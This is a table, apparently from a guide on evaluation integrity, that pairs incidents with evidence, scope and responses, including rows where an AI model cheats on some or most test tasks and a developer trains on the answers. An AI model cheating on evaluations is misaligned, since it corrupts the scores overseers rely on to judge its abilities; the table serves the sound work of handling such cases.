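| Organised fraud at a test centre | Several independent sources | Systemic | Cancel the centre's scores; offer retests | Prosecute organisers; judge each candidate separately | Close the centre; find places for honest students |
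| An AI model cheated in some runs | Transcripts checked by people | Certain tasks | Publish all three figures; rerun repaired tasks | Tell the developer; look for the same behaviour elsewhere | Repair the tasks |
| An AI model cheated on most of the informative tasks | Cheating confirmed, ability unclear | Much of the test | Publish no single score as reliable | Base any restriction on other evidence | Build new tasks |
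| A developer knowingly trained on the answers | Strong evidence from its own records | Every score from that model on the test | Withdraw | Sanction the developer | Keep future tasks private |
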